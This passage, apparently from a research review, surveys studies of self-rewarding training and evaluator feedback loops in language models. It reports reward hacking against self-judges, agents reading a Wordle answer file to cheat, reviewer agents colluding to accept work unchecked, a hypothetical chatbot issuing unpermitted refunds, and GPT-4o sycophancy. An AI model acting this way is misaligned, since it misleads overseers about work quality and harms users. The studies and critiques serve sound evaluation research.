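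The proof describes average updates to one problem in isolation. In a real language model, training on one problem also changes the answers to others. In a multiple-choice test, Hwang and Hwang found that this effect switched some leading answers, but nothing steered the switches towards the right answer.

They also tested an exploration bonus for rare answers, which is easier to apply when a model can write any answer. In a group of *G* samples, an answer that appears *N* times receives a bonus of −*c* log(*N*/*G*). If seven samples out of eight agree, each of the seven receives a reward of 1 for being in the majority, but the dissenting sample's bonus is larger than theirs by *c* log 7. The dissenting sample therefore receives the higher total reward once *c* exceeds 1/log 7, or about 0.51.

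The required size of the bonus also depends on where the developer adds it. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In a group split seven to one, this increases the majority's reward lead over the minority from 1 to 3.02, so a bonus added after the division has to be about three times as large as one added before it to have the same effect.

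Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that had started with real disagreement among the model's answers collapsed onto one answer. Adding a bonus of strength 0.6 before the division reduced this to 2% or less, but 62% to 77% still collapsed when the bonus was added after the division.

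| Model | A single answer is right | At least one of 32 answers is right | Right answer after a separate model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority-vote training | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority-vote training with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved more right answers but removed nearly all the improvement in single answers. When a separate model chose among the samples, the untrained model did best. A developer who already has a good selector might therefore do better to skip majority-vote training on problems like these, although the result comes from one small model and problems chosen to be difficult.

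### Training against a judge that reads the answer

A model that judges its own answers can raise its reward without making those answers agree with each other, as long as each one looks correct to it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve grade-school mathematics problems and then asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with true answers.

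When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and relied on assertions such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four judges (the model itself and frozen models from three other families) made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Freezing the judge does not solve this problem. In the shorter runs, a frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as a judge that changed with the agent, and accuracy also began to fall under two frozen judges from other model families. Freezing works for majority votes because it stops the labels from changing with the agent, but with a frozen judge the agent can still hack the reward by exploiting weaknesses the judge already has.

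Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's judgements of its own answers can depart from the truth. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems and judged them itself. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study. Zhou measured true accuracy by comparing the model's final answers with the known solutions to 1,319 test problems. The judge never saw these solutions, and training did not use them.

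The model's approval rate for its own answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The agent's answers had changed so that the original judge, too, accepted more of the wrong ones. On a set of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. The later wrong answers that it accepted were on average shorter than before and neatly set out, with errors in the arithmetic.

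In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation in the main experiment came from training on the judge's verdicts. Even with this reward, accuracy rose by only about 0.03, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence about how much a model can learn from its own judgement. The stronger finding is that the judge increasingly accepted wrong answers.

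### How large the gap can become

If *a* is accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects, the pass rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

This bound follows from the definitions, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative result is that training brought the gap to 0.735, close to the limit of 0.791 set by the starting accuracy of 0.209.

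When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.836 and the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 0.086, out of a possible 0.164. This gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. The judge was still poor at detecting errors and accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. On a test of factual questions where accuracy was 0.893, the judge was slightly too strict, so the pass rate fell just below accuracy.

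Different judges did not reliably catch the errors either. Zhou had several other models judge the same answers, without any further training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the agent itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

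These figures come from the run in which the panel did best. Averaged over three runs, it accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The agent also learned to make errors that convinced a judge outside the panel, Qwen3-14B, which accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after.

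This outcome is common but does not always occur. When Gemma-3-12B was both agent and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou found that the order in which the judge worked mattered more than the judge's size or model family. When Qwen3-4B was told to recompute the answer and reject the agent's if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the agent's answer.

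A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so independent checking would have accepted at most about 7% of wrong answers. The judge accepted 71.9%, ten times that limit, which shows that its supposed recalculation relied on the answer it was shown.

A judge that solves each problem without seeing the agent's answer also works as a reward. When Zhou repeated the training with such a judge, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as it had in the main experiment.

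The improvement depends on a judge that can already solve the problem. Here the judge solved 93% of problems and the agent only about 20%, because the experiment suppressed the agent's reasoning. A developer with such a capable judge could use its answers as training labels instead. In a harder test on programming tasks, the judge chose among 16 programs, and hidden software tests measured whether its choice worked. Having the judge solve the task first reduced the gap between its approval and the test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

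The task also needs an answer that the judge can compare with its own. The telephone company's judge could write its own reply to a customer before reading the chatbot's, but two good replies rarely match word for word. The judge would have to decide whether they were equivalent, and the chatbot might learn to influence that decision.

### Adding a few true answers

Giving the judge a few true answers can also stabilise self-judging. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but included the true answer in the judge's prompt for a fraction of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when that fraction was 10%, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it was 1%.

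They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward could also explain why so few are needed. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution a 95% probability of "Yes" and a persuasive wrong one 99%. The wrong solution's reward is then about 0.04 higher. If the judge has the true answer, it might give the wrong solution a probability of only 0.1%, which lowers the reward by nearly 7. If the judge has the true answer for one problem in a hundred, the average loss of 0.07 exceeds the average gain of 0.04. The agent can't tell which problems are checked, because the true answer appears only in the judge's prompt.

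By this reasoning, a simple pass-or-fail reward might need more true answers, since a single failure could lower the reward by at most one point. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this, and their result covers only one model on grade-school mathematics.

### Combining models that answer independently

Panels of judges failed in both self-judging studies, but an ensemble worked well in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). That paper measures the bias in self-generated rewards in three ways. For a group of *G* answers, let *r* be the reward an answer received, *r*\* the reward it would have earned from the true answer, and *r̃* the reward it would have earned from its own model alone:

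$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*| \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i| \qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Reward noise* is the average error in the reward. In the example with answers 15, 15, 15, 12 and 12, all five rewards are wrong, so the noise is 1. *Self-feedback bias* measures how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion. In majority-vote training, the reward and the model's opinion are identical, so the bias is also 1.

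*Symmetry bias* measures whether the errors favour wrong answers. It equals FN/FP − *p*/(1 − *p*), where FN is the reward that right answers should have received but didn't, FP is the reward that wrong answers received but shouldn't have, and *p* is accuracy. The bias is zero if errors are equally common among right and wrong answers, and negative if wrong answers receive too much reward. Suppose the model also answers a second problem correctly all five times. Across both problems, FN/FP is 2/3, but seven answers are right and three are wrong, so the symmetry bias is 2/3 − 7/3, or about −1.67.

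To separate these effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and added errors of each kind to otherwise correct rewards. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, undeserved rewards did more harm than missing ones. Self-feedback bias helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

Tan and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards* (RLER), trains two versions of the agent on different problems. But both versions answer every problem, and the reward depends on their pooled answers. When most of the pooled answers agree, the method rewards the majority answer as usual. When agreement is weaker, it gives partial credit to less common answers and trains on fewer of the samples that gave the majority answer. The developer then merges the two versions into one model. They tested the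 method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, the dataset on which ordinary majority-vote training had collapsed.

| Reward | Average accuracy on six tests | At least one of eight answers is right |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Self-judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |

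Training with RLER raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 13.2 for training with true answers, while training with the self-judge left the model much worse than before. But every reward computed without true answers, including RLER, reduced the chance that at least one of eight answers was right. RLER made the model more consistent without increasing the range of problems it could solve in several attempts.

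This ensemble may have succeeded where the panels failed because its members answer independently. Each version of the agent works out its own solution, as Zhou's judge does when it answers first, whereas the failed panels evaluated a solution they had been shown. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish that this is the reason. Two versions of one model are also likely to share some mistakes, and those will still earn a reward.

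### Which models and tasks benefited

The largest successes came from models that were already good at the task. Rahman and colleagues compared several models on 1,024 training problems and found that majority-vote training produced lasting gains in both mathematics and science only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science and then collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B, from another family, got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Rewarding a model for its confidence in each word, a third form of self-reward, led to collapse in every setting.

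The difference between Qwen and Llama was due at least partly to earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on about 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model substantially, but it did not when they had used the same problems with the reasoning removed from the solutions.

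These findings agree with *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which concludes that rewards based on a model's own outputs strengthen the preferences it already has. Such rewards help while the model's confidence correlates with correctness, but every method tested eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. The paper still recommends them for brief training on the test problems themselves. In Tan and colleagues' tests, RLER improved steadily up to about a million samples, but this doesn't rule out a collapse with further training.

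The length of training can reverse a conclusion about whether it helps. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which one part of a model writes problems and another learns from majority answers to them. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on separate problems peaked at round 4 and was clearly declining by round 9. Common warning signs, such as less varied outputs, did not reveal the decline. The paper proposes stopping when a round's text adds little that could not be predicted from the previous round's, and its measure of this new material reached zero at round 3. The measure needs no true answers, but it detects a lack of new material rather than a rise in errors, so it could miss a model that keeps making new mistakes.

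The range of model sizes tested also limits these findings. Zhou saw gaps of 0.53 to 0.64 in Qwen models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters when their reasoning was suppressed, so increasing the size within that range did not remove the problem. Most of the other experiments used agents with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A much larger model might solve more of the problems, which would leave fewer errors to reward, but it might also write more convincing wrong answers.

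Nearly all the tasks had a single right answer that a program could check. Majority voting can't be applied directly to essays or customer support, because responses rarely match exactly. A model can still judge its own responses on such tasks, but a developer would find errors in its judgement harder to notice without a hidden exact-match check.

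## Experiments with agents that adapt without retraining

An agent can adapt to its evaluator without being retrained. A language model with fixed weights still responds to its *context*, the text it receives before each answer, and its earlier behaviour can change that text. The change may come through a memory file of past attempts and scores, or through the outside world, as when an agent edits a program and later has to work with the edited version.

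Suppose the telephone company stops training its chatbot and instead puts last week's best-rated replies in its prompt as examples. The chatbot imitates their length, with some variation, and customers rate longer replies slightly higher, so each week's examples are 10% longer than the previous week's. After twelve weeks, replies have grown from 60 words to about 190. Deleting the examples would bring replies back to 60 words at once, because the chatbot's weights never changed.

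So far only the agent has adapted. If an LLM judge reads the same examples to learn what a good reply looks like, the evaluator changes too.

### In-context reward hacking

*Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes two mechanisms by which a deployed model can use feedback in its context to pursue a goal more effectively while causing harm.

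In *output refinement*, the agent keeps revising an output in response to feedback. If the telephone company's chatbot rewrote an advertisement each time it saw how many people had clicked, it might make the offer sound a little better in each version until the advertisement was false. In *policy refinement*, the agent changes how it goes about the task. If the billing system rejected a refund, the chatbot might look for another way to issue it, including one it had no permission to use.

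In Pan and colleagues' experiments, both effects grew with more rounds of feedback, so a single-round test could miss them. Neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. People may forget to write down a safety constraint, and models may not follow those they are given. Pan and colleagues recommend testing with more feedback cycles, several simulated feedback loops and some unusual observations.

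The evaluator can stay the same throughout. The people who click on the advertisement may respond to exaggeration in week ten as they did in week one. But one of Pan and colleagues' real-world examples is AI companions that influence human behaviour for the worse. There the evaluator may change, because a companion's user is also the person who rates it, like Bob the conspiracy theorist.

### One agent under three evaluators

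*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, by Park and Choi, compared three evaluators to test how much depends on what the evaluator can observe. The agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. In each round it proposed a change, and the evaluator either accepted it or rejected it, which restored the previous version. The three evaluators were the agent's own report, a stronger model acting as judge, and a count of simulated sign-ups.

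The simulated users supplied the ground truth in all three arrangements. Their chance of signing up depended on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps in the process, and whether there was a clear sign-up button. Within a run, the same users visited every version, so luck could not make a worse page look better. Park and Choi kept the simulator on a separate network and checked before each run that the agent could not fetch a secret string from it. They also searched the agent's files for that string in every round and never found it.

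Each evaluator had three runs of six rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but there was none in 56% of them. The table shows averages over the three runs, which began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
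| Stronger model as judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The evaluator in the last row accepted only changes that raised sign-ups, so its zero is true by definition and only the other two rows are findings.

The agent ended 19% below its best result when its own report was the evaluator. In one run, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds by removing unnecessary steps and writing a clearer page. It then added a line about other satisfied users, an email box and a customer's testimonial, predicting that each would help. Each addition lowered sign-ups, and the run ended with 91 sign-ups.

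The judge read the full files and the exact changes. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions can slow a page and drive users away. It still accepted 40% of the changes that brought no gain and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It approved a redesigned opening section as clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have raised sign-ups by 15 and 16 because it judged that they had broken some links.

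Park and Choi conclude that the judge lacked information rather than ability. It could measure the size of a page, but the files didn't show how strongly users would react to that size. They tested this explanation with a second task, where success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no errors on this task. The agent's own report remained useless, and half of the changes accepted based on it achieved nothing.

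The second task differed from the first in difficulty as well as in where the evidence was, because counting fields and words is much easier than predicting what will persuade people. In Zhou's self-judging experiment, the judge was given the whole arithmetic problem and still accepted most of the wrong answers. Visible evidence is therefore necessary for a judge that only reads text, but it isn't always sufficient.

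Park and Choi also tested a variant in which they told the agent only whether the simulator had accepted its change, not how many people had signed up. The final average was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the sign-up numbers. Most of the benefit of the outside measurement therefore seems to come from blocking bad changes, although three runs are too few to rule out some benefit from showing the agent the numbers.

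Park and Choi acknowledge that they tested only one agent model and one judge, and that they chose how strongly the simulated users reacted to each feature, which affects the size of every gap in the table. They also disclose that they changed their main measure after drafting the plan. The original measure counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. All three evaluators would have scored 0% on it, because the bad changes accepted in the first task all did damage.

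The simulator was an imperfect measure of a website too. It rewarded the agent for removing the step that confirms a user's email address. The judge had rejected this change because it would add unverified accounts, and a real company might well prefer the judge's decision. Real sign-up figures are also noisy and arrive late, so a rule that accepts every measured rise would lead to mistakes that could not occur in this simulator.

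All the models' weights stayed fixed, but the judge read its own past verdicts on the agent's work, which could have contaminated its later ones. The experiment does not show whether this happened, because Park and Choi never removed the verdict history while keeping everything else the same. Missing information is enough to explain the judge's errors. The errors accumulated in the website, because every harmful change an evaluator accepted became the starting point for the next round.

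A real product had prompted the study. An agent ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and 61 cycles, and it counted a cycle as successful if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. Noticing the stagnation did not help, because describing it counted as new analysis. After the operators switched to an outside evaluator that looked for real results, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. The operators changed the criterion and the evaluator together, so it is unclear from this case which change made the difference.

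### Repeating an exploit that worked

Memory can also make an agent more likely to exploit a weakness again. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while keeping the earlier games in their context. The agents could browse files, one of which contained the answer, and the software recorded an exploit whenever an agent read that file.

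Three models played 20 sequences of ten games each. They often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again. Two other models never used it in this setting.

Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, but there are simpler explanations. An agent that has found the file knows where to look next time. Differences between models could also produce the same pattern, even if memory had no effect. If one model cheated in 90% of its games and another never did, the overall rate would be 45%, but the rate among games that followed an earlier exploit would be 90%. Deleting the first exploit from an agent's memory halfway through a sequence would show how much the memory contributes.

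The evaluator in this experiment never changed, since every win counted the same however the agent achieved it. In separate single-game tests, Roth and colleagues found that forbidding exploits in the prompt made them less common but did not eliminate them. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' warning about relying on prompts.

### Agents that approve each other's work

When agents review each other's work, memory can change the evaluator as well. Shi, Zhang and Yang showed this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), with a game that two later studies use. Two agents each complete a task, such as checking a piece of code, and then accept or reject the other's result. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of its partner's work. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so they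 must reject every time to follow the rules.

The reward favours blind acceptance over blind rejection when the partner is usually right. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct. If the partner is right with probability *p*, accepting everything earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting everything earns 10(1 − *p*). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured a success rate of 86% to 87%. At 86%, accepting everything earns an average of 8.6 points and rejecting everything earns 1.4.

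An agent that follows the rules is therefore repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong. After each episode, it saves a private note to its memory. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted its partner's work in the next episode. The feedback then marked this as correct. According to Luo and colleagues, 98 of the 100 agents based on the open model Qwen3.6 wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% after other notes.

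In 93.6% of the runs across ten models, both agents ended up accepting without the log in at least one episode. In Luo and colleagues' own runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents accepted 72.5% of all work, and the paper's other figures imply rates of about 71% for correct work and 81% for faulty work. Only 26 pieces of work were faulty, so the difference may be chance, but the reviews clearly did not favour correct work.

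A penalty for accepting faulty work would have to be surprisingly large to remove the incentive. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1 point and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. Luo and colleagues show that blind acceptance still pays better than blind rejection whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}$$

The extra penalty λ must be above 11 at a success rate of 87%, and above 36 at 95%. More capable agents make the problem worse because their partners lose less by not checking.

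### What keeps mutual approval going

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) saved games in which both agents had accepted twice, then resumed each with a single change. He used 15 saved games for each of three models and a tighter message limit than in the original game. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes after the change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
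|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards end, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end, and past messages are deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards end, and both memories are deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted in the same episode. The reward was therefore needed to start the habit, but memory could sustain it afterwards. Removing part of the memory often failed to end the habit because the agents had recorded the same lesson in several places. GPT-6-Luna depended on the past messages, while DeepSeek continued as before without them.

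Cahyono also deleted the memory of only one agent in each pair, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. With rewards off, the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The newcomers never accepted. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, so they had identical weights and differed only in what they remembered. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that an evaluator itself can change without retraining.

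If rewards continued, the remaining agent could speed up the return of mutual approval. Gemini pairs with one experienced agent reached mutual approval within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for pairs of newcomers. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. All pairs of DeepSeek newcomers reached it without an experienced agent.

The agents responded to new conditions rather than simply repeating themselves. When Cahyono told them that complete logs could now be sent, and planted errors in one agent's work, the other accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results. It had learned through its memory to rely on a summary when no log was available, and it went back to checking once it had one.

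Most of the change in these evaluators came from the reward, but some came from persuasion by the agents under review. In 5 of the 15 Gemini games and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek games, mutual approval began with an explicit agreement in the chat. One Gemini agent suggested that they accept each other's work whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable, because they couldn't send full logs.

The results may overstate how persistent the habit is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had formed it within ten episodes. The game also has a rule that nobody can follow and a reward for ignoring it. Companies set deadlines that leave no time for a proper review, but they rarely tell the reviewer after every case whether the work was correct. Without such regular feedback, agents might learn the habit more slowly or not at all.

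### Liu's studies of preference coupling

Zewen Liu's 2026 papers examine agents that learn which style of answer an evaluator prefers. The main one, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), audits several evaluators. The agent has eleven instructions to choose from, such as "Solve step by step" or "Think outside the box". Its only memory is a weight for each instruction, which determines how often it uses that instruction. In every round, a language model writes one answer with the chosen instruction and one with the step-by-step instruction. The evaluator picks the better answer, and the chosen instruction gains weight if its answer wins and loses weight otherwise.

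*Preference coupling* means that habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. Let *w*<sub>B</sub> be the weights after training only on task type B, and *w*<sub>A→B</sub> the weights after training first on type A and then on type B. The *coupling coefficient* is

$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert_2}{\lVert w_B \rVert_2}$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. With only two instructions, if training on B alone gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and training on A first gives 0.8 and 0.2, then γ is 0.6. Liu calls values above about 0.5 substantial.

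A second measure, the *normalised entropy* *H*, describes how varied the agent's choices are:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} w_i \ln w_i$$

*H* equals 1 if all eleven instructions have the same weight and 0 if the agent uses only one. An agent that splits its choices evenly between two instructions has an *H* of 0.29.

The tasks were text problems and visual problems, though most of the visual problems were described in words. The table gives the coupling from text to visual tasks for six of the conditions in the audit.

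| Evaluator | Runs | Average γ | Runs with γ of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2026 | 8 | 1.176 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 1.145 | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 1.059 | 0% |
| qwen-plus | 30 | 0.187 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-chat, judging its own answers | 30 | 0.033 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, June 2026 | 8 | 0.000 | 100% |

A high γ, as in the first three rows, can occur even when the evaluator has no preferences, so it is not by itself strong evidence of coupling. Two runs can end with different weights by chance, or because 30 rounds are too few to undo the earlier training. The update rule also favours whatever the agent already uses, since an instruction gains weight on average if it wins more than a third of its comparisons. In a related test, an evaluator that chose at random concentrated the weights about half as much as GPT-4o did. The audit includes no such baseline for γ, so it's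 unclear how much of the measured coupling comes from the evaluator.

### The missing effect with GPT-4o

Liu attributes the drop from 1.176 to zero to a silent update of GPT-4o between May and June. An update could make the model less consistent, but it can hardly explain values of exactly zero. Under the published rules, every readable verdict changes a weight, so even random verdicts would leave the weights unequal. *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eleven conditions, reports that *H* was 1.000 in every run of the four GPT-4o conditions for which it was measured, so the weights had apparently never moved.

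The most likely explanation is that no usable verdicts reached the program. The survey raises the possibility that GPT-4o's judgments were missing, and says the values may be artefacts of the June version of its API rather than evaluator behaviour. On 27 June, the same dated version of the model, reached through a different company's gateway, again gave values of around 1. That result is also uncertain, because the survey lists GPT-4o through that gateway at zero. *EPC* (2026), a description of the measurement protocol published without authors' names, republishes these results and says that nobody had repeated the GPT-4o measurements through OpenAI's own service.

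Missing verdicts may also explain the other low averages in the table. With qwen-plus as the evaluator, 25 of the 30 runs gave exactly zero, so the other five must have averaged about 1.1. When DeepSeek-chat judged itself, the single nonzero run must have been about 1.0. These values are as high as those in the first three rows. A second set of ten runs in the survey, also with DeepSeek judging itself, averaged 0.936.

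This undermines the survey's main conclusion, that evaluators with little coupling give less reliable measurements. Liu measures unreliability as the spread of a five-run average divided by its mean, and reports 2.42 for DeepSeek judging itself. If one run in 30 gives a fixed positive value and the rest give zero, that ratio is 2.41. For qwen-plus, the same calculation gives 1.00, and Liu reports 1.025. We would therefore expect the apparent trade-off to arise from mixing failed runs with ordinary ones.

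Even sound measurements of this kind would show only an agent adapting to a fixed evaluator. The evaluator in Liu's experiments receives two answers at a time and has no memory, so the agent cannot change it. If GPT-4o did change between May and June, its developer or the gateway caused the change.

### An attempt to reduce the coupling

Liu (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Calibrating the Evaluator*. The evaluator gave the probability that one answer was better instead of naming the better one, and the program adjusted the weights less when the evaluator was unsure. Over five paired runs, average coupling fell from 0.924 to 0.744 in one direction and from 1.580 to 0.806 in the other.

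*EPC* is inconsistent about its evaluator and its results. It names the evaluator as GPT-4o in one passage and GLM-5.2 in another, and it reports the reduction as 20% to 49% in some places and 23% to 31% in others. The comparison also changed more than the form of the verdict. According to the equations, an ordinary win multiplies an instruction's weight by 1.08, while a fully confident verdict in the new version adds 0.08 to it. For an instruction that starts with a weight of one-eleventh, the second change is eleven times as large as the first. *EPC* also describes the ordinary rule as addition, which would make the comparison fairer but contradicts the equations.

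Lower coupling is not necessarily an improvement. A program that barely adjusted its weights would have almost no coupling, but it would also learn almost nothing about which instructions work. The study did not measure whether the agent's answers got better, so the lower coupling could mean that a harmful bias was removed or only that all learning slowed down.

The number of papers makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The survey and *EPC* largely reuse the audit's data, and an earlier paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), belongs to the same series. Liu acknowledges in the survey that all the conditions come from one research group. A useful replication would access a fixed version of an open model directly, record every verdict and include an evaluator that chooses at random.

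## Deployed chatbots and training on user feedback

Commercial chatbots adapt through training and memory. A developer may reward a model for thumbs-up ratings, give it notes about each user and use its answers to train the next model. Chatbot companies have published a few accounts of what went wrong.

### How a reward for one personality spread

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff looked for verbal tics. They found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider this alarming. OpenAI later traced the goblin habit to a misplaced reward.

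Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs produced during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without either word.

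This reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training when the prompt did not include them. All the personalities share one set of weights, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can affect the others.

The habit also entered the data for *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate prepared answers. Developers often reuse earlier models' outputs for this purpose. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

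OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with Nerdy. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to mention these creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which suppressed the words but didn't change the weights that made them likely. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

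| Link in the loop | OpenAI's evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | The size of the advantage |
| The habit spreads beyond Nerdy | Similar proportional rises with and without the Nerdy prompt | A training run without the reward |
| Outputs with the habit enter SFT data | Many examples in GPT-5.5's data | Which model and personality wrote them |
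| The SFT data strengthen the habit | More mentions in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 | A version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples |
| The outputs change the reward model | None | A reward model retrained on such outputs |

OpenAI says the outputs could also have ended up in preference data, but does not report retraining a reward model on them. The case therefore shows that the agent's training data was contaminated, but the evaluator may never have changed. Even the effect of the SFT data is uncertain, because OpenAI may also have used the faulty reward to train GPT-5.5.

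### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings contributed more directly to an earlier failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic* (inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

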